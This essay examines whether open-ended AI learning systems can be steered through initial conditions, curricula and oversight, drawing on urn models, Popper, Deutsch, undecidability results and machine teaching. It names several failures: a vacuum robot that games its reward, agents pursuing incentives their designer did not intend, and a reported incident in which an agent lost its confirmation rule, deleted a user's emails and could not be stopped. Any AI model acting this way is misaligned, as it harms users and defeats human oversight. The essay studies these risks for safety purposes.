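# Can open-ended learning systems be controlled through their initial conditions and training curricula?

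## What open-ended learning is and what controlling it would mean

Open-ended learning keeps producing new things and has no set endpoint. The usual examples are biological evolution, which has led from simple cells to trees, eyes and brains, and human science and technology. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, have tried for decades to write programs that do the same. More recently, machine learning researchers have taken up this aim, often building on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

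A laboratory that starts an open-ended learning system may want it to produce new medicines but no new poisons. How much of the system's later output can the laboratory determine in advance by choosing its initial state, the order of its tasks, or the content of its data? Answering this requires a testable definition of "open-ended" and some idea of what control could mean for products nobody has seen yet.

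### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts and tries to predict what comes next. An artefact can be any output, such as a design, a behaviour, a program or a theory. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artefacts are both novel and learnable.

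Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, adopted the definition and stated it in terms of prediction errors. Let $M_t$ stand for what the observer has learned from the first $t$ artefacts, and let $\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})$ be the loss, a number that grows as the observer's prediction of a later artefact $A_{t'}$ gets worse. Write $L(t, t')$ for the average of this loss over chance, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})]$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $t'$, some $t^*$ beyond $t'$ gives

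$$L(t, t^*) > L(t, t').$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artefact, and a still later one will be harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

$$L(t', t^*) < L(t, t^*) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < t^*,$$

so that an observer who has seen more of the sequence always predicts the rest of it better.

A toy case satisfies both conditions. Suppose the loss is the number of steps between the last artefact the observer saw and the one they are predicting. After the observer has seen ten artefacts, the loss is 10 on the twentieth and 20 on the thirtieth, so later artefacts are harder to predict. After they have seen fifteen, the loss on the twentieth drops to 5, so seeing more artefacts improves their predictions.

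Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but learns nothing from them. An engineering student is surprised by the designs and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs but finds nothing new in them. Open-endedness therefore depends on the observer, who is usually a human in questions of safety.

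The same machine can also be set up to fail the test. If it draws designs at random from one fixed recipe, the student can easily learn the recipe's statistics. After that, later designs are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the system fails on novelty. Hughes and colleagues make this point with a television that shows uniform static. If someone keeps switching the machine to a new and unrelated recipe, the surprises continue, but past designs don't help the student predict the next one, so the system fails on learnability. If the machine has a fixed goal, such as finding the lightest wing that will carry a certain load, it may surprise the student during the search. Once it has found that wing, the goal requires no further designs, and novelty stops.

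Taken literally, both conditions cover an infinite future, which no one can check, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated world, trained for about a month before its novelty began to level off. The observer's limited memory can also end open-endedness. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and from then on having read more articles no longer helps them with the next.

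### How present AI systems learn, and where they stand

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the program's performance on some measure. For a language model, the first and largest stage is pretraining, which adjusts the weights to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text and has no particular manner of its own. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to give it the behaviour its makers want.

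Reinforcement learning trains a system without showing it correct answers. The learner acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The learner's actions also affect what it experiences next, which is one reason so much work on open-ended AI uses this method. The International AI Safety Report found that gains in capability come increasingly from refining models after the main training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

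Hughes and colleagues argue that pretraining on a fixed dataset does not make a model open-ended. The network was able to learn the distribution of the data, so an observer capable of modelling the same data will eventually learn it too. The model's outputs then stop being novel to that observer, as with the television static. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. No human can hold the whole dataset in mind, so the model may seem open-ended to people for a long time. Developers also retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with the world, and a model that responds to a changing context can in principle recombine what it knows without limit.

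Sheth and colleagues place many current systems, such as language models with a lasting memory and agents that modify their own instructions, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. Fully open-ended AI was not yet in wide use when they wrote, so evidence about controlling it has to come from partly open-ended systems, or from animals, people and evolution. Each of these differs from fully open-ended AI in its own way.

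### The levers, and corrections during the run

Before a run, a designer chooses the initial conditions, the curriculum, and the content of the data. Initial conditions are everything fixed before learning starts: the architecture (the layout of the network), the starting weights or, in an animal, the genome, the built-in rewards, and the random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of a training run). The curriculum is the selection and order of the tasks or data. Content is a separate choice because two sets of examples of equal difficulty, in a similar order, can show a learner very different behavior.

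Open-loop steering means choosing the initial conditions and training curriculum in advance and then leaving them alone. Closed-loop steering means observing the system as it runs and correcting its data, its rewards or the selection of what survives. A heating timer is open-loop and works well as long as the weather is what its owner expected. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating.

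Sheth and colleagues doubt that open-loop steering will work for long, because guidance that suited a system's early state may stop working as the system acquires skills and changes its surroundings. They want people to monitor the artefacts, choose which ones pass into the next round, and step in when something goes wrong. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) likewise suggests that humans might change the incentives while the system is running. Both papers acknowledge that human attention is slow and expensive, and that the artefacts become harder to judge as they become more complex.

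In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm, other agents or the learner itself generates the tasks during training. The curriculum responds to the learner, but it does so by following a rule its designer wrote, often to keep the tasks difficult but solvable. It doesn't correct for results the designer would dislike on seeing them. A designer who writes the rule and doesn't intervene afterward is therefore still using open-loop control, and has less control over the actual sequence of tasks than someone who wrote the list by hand.

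Control also comes in degrees. Coarse control fixes the general kind or distribution of outcomes, and fine control fixes the particular outcome. The owner of the aircraft machine has coarse control if they can ensure that every design is a glider, or that about a tenth of them are. Fine control would mean getting one specific wing. The novelty condition makes it doubtful that anyone could specify every later artefact beforehand, but it leaves a good deal of room for coarse control. That would be enough for many purposes, since someone who wants to avoid poisons, for example, does not need to know which medicines the system will produce.

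### From the designer's wish to the product

Even coarse control is indirect. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which one can ask what an open-ended search is for:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures that the algorithm actually applies.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves come to pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

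In ordinary machine learning, designers try to reward directly what they want. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, scores it on accuracy. Even then, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. In open-ended search, the incentives are less directly tied to the goal. Designers often have no way to score what they want, so they have to guess which incentives will eventually produce it.

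Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution to show how much a designer's goal, the explicit incentive and the agents' own drives can differ. In their example, a designer starts evolution in order to obtain beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, which seems to have nothing to do with intelligence. The humans who eventually evolve pursue neither directly. They are driven by hunger and sexual desire, which served survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment but now coexist with obesity and birth control.

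The levers in the previous section all act on explicit incentives and the conditions around them, while the designer cares about what the agents finally do. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, or to an organisation that allocates research funds. A regulator can make pollution expensive but cannot decide which firm will invent a cleaner process, and some firms will find a way to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

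Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that the designer should simply force the levels into agreement. They argue that much of what people value exists because humans grew beyond the drive to reproduce, and that a species that single-mindedly maximised reproduction would have discarded justice and deep intellectual work as waste. This is a fair argument against treating every divergence as a failure, but it rests on one case, in which humans are judging their own values and were always likely to approve of them. It gives little reason to expect that the next open-ended process will drift towards something its designer would approve of.

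How well a designer can work through such indirect means is partly an empirical question, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment. They would assume that the ideal objective has been written down perfectly, then train a second program to choose the explicit incentives that lead an open-ended search to it. This would not solve the problem of stating what the designer wants, but it would test separately whether the search can be steered at all.

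### Path dependence and attractors in two small models

A starting point has a lasting effect when the process preserves or amplifies differences between runs. Early events and chance events then shape the final outcome, which is called path dependence. A process can also shrink these differences until many starting points lead to the same state or set of states, called an attractor. Two models small enough to work out by hand illustrate the two cases.

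A Pólya urn is a container of coloured balls. At each step, you draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, the first draw is equally likely to be either colour. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blues. The two mixed orders have probability 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained no reds, one red or two.

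The pattern holds for any number of draws $n$. Each sequence with $k$ reds has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of drawing $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) explains that the share of red converges to a limit that is itself random. The share may settle near 0.2 in one run and near 0.7 in another with the same start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

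The designer can still do something with the start. For $a$ red and $b$ blue balls the final share follows what statisticians call a beta distribution, with mean $a/(a+b)$ and variance $ab/((a+b)^2(a+b+1))$. Three starts give these values:

| Start | Mean final share of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 10 red, 90 blue | 0.1 | 0.03 |

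Increasing the initial weights narrows the spread of outcomes, and making them uneven shifts the centre of the distribution. Both are coarse control in the sense above, because the initial weights fix only the distribution from which the outcome is randomly drawn.

The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that the first handful of draws in such a process largely determines the long-run share. Deliberate interference also has more effect early on. Adding ten red balls to an urn that holds one ball of each colour raises the expected final share of red from 0.5 to 0.92. Adding them when the urn already holds fifty of each raises it only to about 0.55.

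The urn is a long way from open-ended, since it will only ever contain red and blue. A somewhat closer variant starts with a single black ball, and whenever we draw black, we return it with a ball of a colour not seen before. The chance of a new colour at draw $n$ is then $1/n$, and after 1,000 draws the urn will hold between seven and eight colours on average. If it starts with ten black balls, the average is about 47. The starting number of black balls therefore affects how much variety will appear, but we can't use it to predict which colour will dominate.

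In the opposite kind of process, a quantity might keep nine tenths of its distance from a fixed point at each step. After 50 steps, $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the original distance remains. If the fixed point is zero, starts at 100 and −40 end up at about 0.5 and −0.2. Shocks fade in the same way, so one at step 10 has shrunk to about 1.5% of its original size by step 50. A designer who adjusts the starting position of this process is wasting effort, because the rule of change determines where it ends up. That rule may itself be among the initial conditions, as an architecture or a built-in reward, so the designer needs to find out which initial conditions have lasting effects.

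A small change of rule can turn the first kind of process into the second. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and also some of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of red always tends to one half, whatever the starting mix, even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. But a short calculation shows that, with those numbers, once the share has drifted away from one half, the number of draws has to grow by a factor of more than $10^{150}$ before the expected gap halves. This urn is therefore path-dependent in any run that will actually take place, and an attractor is useful to a designer only if the process reaches it in time.

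One has to measure which of the two pictures fits an open-ended system. Ecoffet and colleagues list path dependence among the reasons why the effects of even subtle changes to the starting conditions might be intractable to predict, but they add that open-ended search may also contain higher-level regularities that act as attractors. They propose running a search for a fixed time, forking it into several copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. For the one-and-one urn, copies forked at the start end with a spread of 0.29, while copies forked after 98 draws, when the urn holds 30 red and 70 blue balls, end with a spread of about 0.05. In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues knew of only preliminary work on chance in evolutionary algorithms, and none of it covered controllability or the newer open-ended methods.

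## Theory: what can be settled in advance about a learner

Measuring how far copies of a run drift apart takes experiments, but some limits on what can be known in advance might follow from logic alone. Several authors claim to have found such limits. If they are right, some things about an open-ended learner could not be determined by any choice of starting state or curriculum. Researchers in machine teaching, who study how to choose the best examples for a learner, have shown how much a teacher can determine when the learner is simple and well understood.

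### Popper on future knowledge

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared in Spanish as *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking historicism, the view that social science should forecast history by discovering its laws or rhythms. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
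2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, illustrates the premise with the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper thought this reasoning sound but not a proof. He published a proof elsewhere, which he called complicated. It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because the prediction would be ready only after the event. He applied the same reasoning to whole societies of predictors that forecast one another.

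The argument covers less than the conclusion suggests. Popper himself said that it rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects them. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. We can also know a good deal about a discovery before anyone makes it. For instance, we know that each digit of π that has not yet been calculated will be between 0 and 9.

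A laboratory observing a learner is also in a different position from a predictor forecasting itself. If the learner is a fixed program and the laboratory knows all its future inputs, a copy on a machine ten times as fast will reach next month's results in three days. The laboratory has made the discoveries early rather than predicted them, so this doesn't refute Popper. But the laboratory gains several weeks to decide how to respond, which may be all it wanted from a prediction.

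His argument applies to artefacts that are new to the designer as well as to the learner, and these are the main reason for building an open-ended system. It does not apply where the designer already knows what the learner will find out, just as a teacher can often predict what a pupil will know by the summer.

### Unpredictability from the definition

Sheth and colleagues derive unpredictability from the definition of open-endedness, under which an observer with frozen knowledge finds later artefacts ever harder to predict. They also assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave the artefact a lower probability. It follows that for any future artefact, some later one will have a lower expected probability. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, a few of which might enable dangerous biological agents. It is hard to foresee at the start which discoveries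 the system will make. They contrast this with reinforcement learning under a fixed reward, where an observer can expect high-reward behaviour to be more likely than low-reward behaviour.

The unpredictability that follows from the definition can be very mild. Imagine a lamp that is either red or green and switches colour with probability 1/10 every minute. An observer who knows this and sees red will expect red with probability 0.9 after one minute, 0.82 after two, and almost exactly 0.5 after half an hour. Later colours are always harder to predict, and a more recent look at the lamp always improves the prediction, so the lamp meets both conditions of the definition. But the observer never does worse than someone guessing a coin toss, and red and green remain the only possible colours.

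Few people would call this lamp open-ended, so the definition probably needs strengthening. We could, for example, require the observer's error to grow without limit. Particular artefacts would then become much harder to predict, but they could all still share some property that the observer knows in advance. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own argument. Novelty and learnability alone do not imply a drift away from human values, they say, because deriving such a drift also requires some notion of human values.

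### Deutsch on what a thinking program will never think

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means a program that thinks as people do, creating explanations that did not exist before. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI creates knowledge by guessing and then criticising its guesses.
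2. Goals are ideas too, so the AGI also creates and revises its goals as it goes along.
3. The whole space of ideas must therefore be open to it, and it must choose among them by its own methods and criteria.
4. So nobody can prove, by examining an AGI's starting state, that a given thought will never occur to it. The only way to find out is to run the program.

Deutsch allows that an AGI's program may be deterministic, because an AGI that used random numbers would still be an AGI if a fixed formula produced them. He also means more than that the program is hard to predict, which he says is true of ordinary AI as well. It may be impossible to guess a chess engine's next move without running the engine, but its designers can know beforehand that it cannot consider losing on purpose or inventing a new game, because they built it that way.

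The last two steps are close to being a definition. Deutsch writes that it *should* not be possible to know in advance which ideas an AGI can never contemplate. If someone proved that a particular program could never contemplate some idea, Deutsch could reply that the program was not an AGI. This protects the claim from counterexamples, but it means that a machine's inventiveness isn't enough to show that the claim applies to it. The claim also has trivial exceptions. For example, a program with a million bits of memory will never hold a random string of two million bits. Deutsch would presumably accept this, since he thinks only differences in speed and memory can let one thinker think what another cannot.

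Running the program can show that the thought occurs, but not that it never will, because a thought that has not occurred by day 90 may still occur on day 91.

### A program that depends on an open problem

Computer science offers exact examples of what Deutsch has in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and do some harmful thing X if it found an exception. The program is deterministic, and we know its starting state completely. Yet to prove that it will never do X, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

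Someone might prove the conjecture and settle this case, but no general method can settle all cases of this kind. Suppose a checker could take the text of any program and always report correctly whether the program would ever do X. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, does X if the report is "never", and otherwise stops without doing X. The report would be false either way, so the checker cannot exist.

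Logicians call a class of questions undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

Undecidability does not rule out a more cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including many harmless ones. A designer does not have to judge every possible program and can choose to build only approved ones. But the approved programs might not include any open-ended learner worth having, and Deutsch would say that they could not include an AGI.

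### A theorem about growing complexity

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) proves, roughly, that if a system keeps adapting to its environment while its complexity grows in a stable way, no algorithm can compute the times at which it is adapted.

The theorem is about computable dynamical systems. Such a system has an initial state $M_0$ and a computable rule $S$, which together determine its state $M_t$ at each time $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. We have a complete description of both the initial state and the rule, so there are no measurement errors of the kind that can ruin a forecast of a chaotic system.

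The next ingredient is a measure of information. The descriptive complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Anyone who has the rule, the initial state and the time can compute the state, so for some constant $c$

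$$K(M_t) \le K(S) + K(M_0) + K(t) + c.$$

The rule and the initial state are fixed, so only the time can add information to a later state. It adds very little, since a number up to a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. Conversely, anyone who has a state can find when it first occurs by running the system until it appears. The complexity of a state and the complexity of the time it first occurs therefore never differ by more than a constant. In this sense, the later states of a deterministic system contain almost no information beyond its initial conditions.

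Descriptive complexity is a poor measure of evolutionary progress, however. A program that merely counts upwards will reach states of any descriptive complexity, and random strings score highest of all. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore use three measures that give low values to random strings as well as to very regular ones:

- Sophistication divides a near-shortest description of a string into a program that captures its structure and the leftover data. Only the length of the program counts.
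- Coarse sophistication makes a similar division but adds a penalty when the whole description is longer than the shortest one.
- Busy beaver logical depth reflects how long a near-shortest program takes to produce the string. The scale comes from the longest-running programs of each length that eventually stop.

They call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity, on such a measure, keeps rising above earlier levels and any drops grow more slowly than the complexity itself.

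They then define adaptation. Let $E$ be a description of the environment. The system is adapted at time $t$ if a short program can work out $E$ from the system's state, or

$$K(E \mid M_t) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted length of the program in bits. In their example, an organism has to find food on a grid. Its genome counts as adapted if biological rules, written as a program of at most $\varepsilon$ bits, turn the genome into the coordinates of the food. Since the environment may change, the theorem requires only that the system be adapted at infinitely many times $\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3, \ldots$

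Even the first such time can be impossible to compute. For example, a system might run another program in the background, outputting a useless string until that program stops and the correct description of the environment from then on. A method that could predict when every system of this kind adapts would solve the halting problem.

The main proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an algorithm could compute $\delta_i$ for every $i$. Each adaptation time could then be described by the algorithm and the number $i$. Most numbers have no description much shorter than themselves, and for these $i$ the two-part description is close to the shortest possible. All the structure is in the algorithm, which is the same for every $i$, and $i$ adds only unstructured data. The sophistication of $\delta_i$ therefore stays below a fixed bound, apart from a term of the order of $\log \log i$, which is about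 10 when $i$ has 300 digits. The same applies to the adapted states, because the rule computes each state from its time. Their complexity keeps falling back to nearly the same low level, which contradicts the assumption that the system is strongly open-ended, so no such algorithm exists.

If we can compute when a system will be adapted, its complexity can't grow in a stable way. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also show that no algorithm can list any infinite subset of the adaptation times.

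### What the theorem covers

Anyone can still compute the system's state at any given step, such as step 1,000,000, by running the rule that far. No algorithm can determine for the whole future when the system will be adapted, which is a separate question from whether it will ever do something harmful.

The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and receives no new information from outside. A learner that receives user requests or sensor readings takes in information that was not in its initial state, so the bound on $K(M_t)$ no longer holds. Its future is also harder to determine from its initial conditions.

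The system must also have infinitely many possible states, because a deterministic system with finitely many eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from then on. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could answer any such question about a closed computer by running it until it repeats. This is impractical, since one megabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

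Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but have proved it for only three. They point out that a known algorithm for generating "deep" strings, which take a long time to compute from a short description, conflicts with the conjecture for the original version of logical depth.

The definitions also seem to imply that no computable system in a computable environment can be strongly open-ended across all its adapted states. The model assumes that the environment is computable, so one can confirm any adaptation time by computing the state at that time, running every program of up to $\varepsilon$ bits on it, and waiting for one of them to print the description of the environment. Doing this for all times in parallel would produce an endless list of adaptation times, which the theorem rules out. If so, the theorem would apply only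 to a selection of adapted states, such as the especially complex ones.

The paper's worked example does not remove this worry. It is a version of an evolutionary model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and no computer could run it because its rule requires a solution to the halting problem. The theorem is good evidence that stable growth in complexity is incompatible with full predictability, but it doesn't establish that anyone could build a machine with that kind of growth. Because the paper defines open-endedness by rising complexity, the theorem also doesn't automatically apply to systems that are open-ended in terms of what an observer can learn.

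### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Remmelt Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research programme that looks for proofs that nobody could keep an AGI safe in the long term. This is a demanding standard, because "long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. But the programme has a useful definition of control, in which one system controls another if it can influence the other to reach some desired subset of its possible states. The controller doesn't need to know which state in the subset will occur, just as a beginner can be sure that a strong chess engine's moves will all be legal without being able to predict them.

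The Goldbach program shows how large the gap between prediction and control can be. If its designer adds a filter that deletes any output matching X, it is easy to prove that the combined system never does X, because every output goes through the filter. Nobody knows whether the program will find an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, but the proof no longer depends on that.

This works only if the filter can recognise X by inspecting the output, and the program can neither affect the world in any other way nor change the filter. Recognising X is trivial if X is printing a particular word. If X is publishing the recipe for a poison, the filter must distinguish poisons from medicines, including substances that nobody has seen before. If the program's outputs are themselves programs that somebody will run, the problem is undecidable again, because blocking exactly those that would ever do X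 would require the impossible checker.

The designer can avoid this problem by blocking too much, for example by letting through only yes-or-no answers or only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. This preserves the guarantee but gives up some of the novelty that made the system worth building. Sheth and colleagues suggest similar restrictions, including sandboxes, limits on real-world actions, caps on how much successive artefacts may differ, and rules that should never be broken.

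A rule that the system can lose is much weaker than a filter. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, in which an agent had been instructed to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed its contents and dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

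A designer can sometimes build a guarantee into the learner instead of placing a filter around it. For example, a machine might start at 7 and keep adding even numbers chosen by an extremely complicated procedure. We may be unable to predict any of its later numbers, but we know they will all be odd, because adding an even number to an odd one always gives an odd number.

The same reasoning would work for a learner that rewrites its own program, provided that the desired property holds at the start and every permitted rewrite preserves it. The initial conditions would then guarantee that property for the learner's entire future. But this is much harder for honesty than for oddness, because nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could reliably check before each rewrite.

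Popper's and Deutsch's arguments concern the particular ideas a system will have, and they don't rule out guarantees about what it does. But those guarantees mostly cover what the system won't do. A filter can stop recipes for poisons from leaving the laboratory, but it can't make the system discover a medicine. To bring about a discovery like that, the designer has to influence what the system tends to do.

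### What Deutsch expects of most AGIs

Deutsch thinks that creating an AGI will be more like raising a child than like ordinary programming. He sees no reason to suppose that AGIs raised without mental coercion, in a society of mainly decent citizens, will generally become enemies of civilisation. He expects that some will, as some people do.

Deutsch can expect most AGIs to be decent and still claim that no one can prove a particular AGI will never want to do harm. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without being able to prove that any particular house won't. In effect, Deutsch is claiming that upbringing gives coarse control over dispositions, although he would probably dislike the word "control".

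His support for the expectation is weaker. All his examples of thinkers are human. He argues that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, and concludes that human concepts such as culture and morality apply to AGIs as well. But people also share evolved feelings, such as attachment to those who raise them, and an AGI could lack these while still guessing and criticising as people do.

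Even if Deutsch is right about most AGIs, the exceptions matter. If each of 10,000 AGIs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an enemy of civilisation, we should expect about ten enemies. Deutsch answers that courts could reduce AGI criminals' resources by fining them, and that people will have access to the same technology and can keep up. The fines are a form of closed-loop steering, since they correct behaviour that the upbringing failed to prevent.

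Deutsch's account of prehistory in the same essay suggests that upbringing can be even more powerful. He thinks that prehistoric people were as capable of creative thought as we are, yet invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. On his account, their societies trained children so thoroughly that as adults they were psychologically unable to depart from tradition. If so, training controlled the output of open-ended thinkers very effectively, but did so by ending their open-endedness. The account is speculative, since Deutsch infers the training from the near absence of innovation. Small populations might also explain that absence. Deutsch accepts that larger populations make faster progress, but he says that population has never been the biggest factor. His only example is ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time, which is thin support for a claim about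 prehistory.

### What a teacher who knows the answer can do

In machine teaching, the teacher already knows what the learner should end up believing and only has to choose the examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a line from 0 to 1. Points to the left of some threshold are labelled "no", and the rest are labelled "yes". The learner sees some labelled points and picks a threshold that fits them. How many points does the learner need to locate the true threshold to within 0.001?

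If the points are random, the gaps between them average about $1/n$ for $n$ points, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000. If the learner can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval with each question, and ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.37 needs only two points. They show 0.3695 with the label "no" and 0.3705 with the label "yes", and any threshold that fits both is close enough. The advantage grows as the required precision increases:

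| Who chooses the examples | Examples for an error of 0.001 | Examples for an error of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random points) | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The learner | about 10 | about 20 |
| A teacher who knows the threshold | 2 | 2 |

The computer scientists Goldman and Kearns introduced a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs, called the teaching dimension. A teaching set for a target is a set of labelled examples that fits the target and none of the other hypotheses the learner might hold. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) gives the definition for a class of hypotheses $\mathcal{G}$ as

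$$\mathrm{Tdim}(\mathcal{G}) = \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \, \inf\{|S| : S \text{ is a teaching set for } g\}.$$

The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the target that needs the most examples. If the line consists of 1,000 separate points, the teaching dimension for thresholds is 2, because two neighbouring points with different labels identify the threshold. On a continuous line, no finite set identifies the threshold exactly, because there is always a gap between the last "no" and the first "yes". This is why the example allows an error.

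The teaching dimension can also be large. Suppose a learner knows that at most one of 1,000 chemicals is poisonous. If one is, the teacher only has to show that one. If none is, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because the learner can't rule out any chemical it hasn't seen. Teaching that something never happens can therefore take many more examples than teaching where it happens.

### How much the teacher has to know

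These results assume a very well-informed teacher. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013), the teacher knows the target, every hypothesis the learner might consider, and how the learner will respond to any set of examples. Zhu calls this teacher "almost omnipotent" and acknowledges that the assumption is strong.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows why knowledge of the learner matters. A student has to learn the slope $\theta$ of a line $y = \theta x$. Suppose that the true slope is 2 and the teacher shows the single point $x = 1$, $y = 2$. A student who uses ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, will get the slope exactly right. But many learning programs use ridge regression, which pulls the estimate towards zero. From one example it computes

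$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the student's estimate is only 1.33. The teacher can compensate by giving the false value $y = 3$, and the estimate is then exactly 2. But if the teacher is wrong about the student and $\lambda$ is actually 1, the same example gives 1.5.

A teacher who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't reliably teach the exact slope with any finite set of examples chosen in advance, but they can test the student along the way. They might show the correct point, ask for a prediction at $x = 1$, and get 1.33. They can then calculate that $\lambda = 0.5$ and that a second example with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$ will bring the estimate to 2. If the answers were noisy, they would need more tests. This is closed-loop steering, and it works here even though the teacher knew too little at the start for open-loop steering.

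The theory has had to change with the type of learner. Early work on the teaching dimension assumed that a learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that those results do not apply to modern learners, which select one hypothesis by optimisation, and calculates the teaching dimension for ridge regression and two other common methods. If a learner updates its weights one example at a time, the teacher must also know the starting weights and the size of each update, and must choose the order of the examples as well as their content.

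### Which conditions open-ended learning breaks

The teacher in these examples knows the target and the learner, and chooses all of the learner's data. The designer of an open-ended system meant to discover new medicines can't use the medicines as the target, because a designer who could specify them would not need the system. But the designer may be able to specify other targets beforehand, such as a disposition to refuse requests for poisons, and may be able to teach the system these without knowing what it will discover.

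The designer knows the learner well at the start but less well later. A laboratory has the complete code and starting weights of its neural network, but having these does not guarantee that it understands how the network will respond to a particular lesson. Later, the learner may consider hypotheses that the teacher did not plan for. The two points around 0.37 are enough for a learner that considers only thresholds. If it begins to consider that the "yes" region might end somewhere, it can no longer infer from those two points whether 0.8 is a "yes".

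Zhu chose to study Bayesian learners, which shift their confidence among a fixed set of hypotheses as data come in, partly because they respond predictably. Deutsch considers Bayesian updating inadequate as an account of thinking for much the same reason, since it chooses among existing guesses and never produces a new one. The best guarantees in machine teaching therefore apply to learners that Deutsch would say do not think.

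When the learner sets its own tasks or trains on its own artefacts, open-ended learning also breaks the condition that the teacher chooses the data. If the teacher supplies 100 examples and the learner then generates 9,900 more, the teacher has chosen only 1% of the total. Whether the teacher's examples continue to constrain the learner depends on how it treats old examples. A learner that must stay consistent with everything it has seen will keep its threshold between 0.3695 and 0.3705 however many examples it adds. One that uses only its latest 1,000 examples will eventually discard both of the teacher's points, and its threshold will then depend on the examples it chose itself.

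## Experiments with genetically identical animals raised alike

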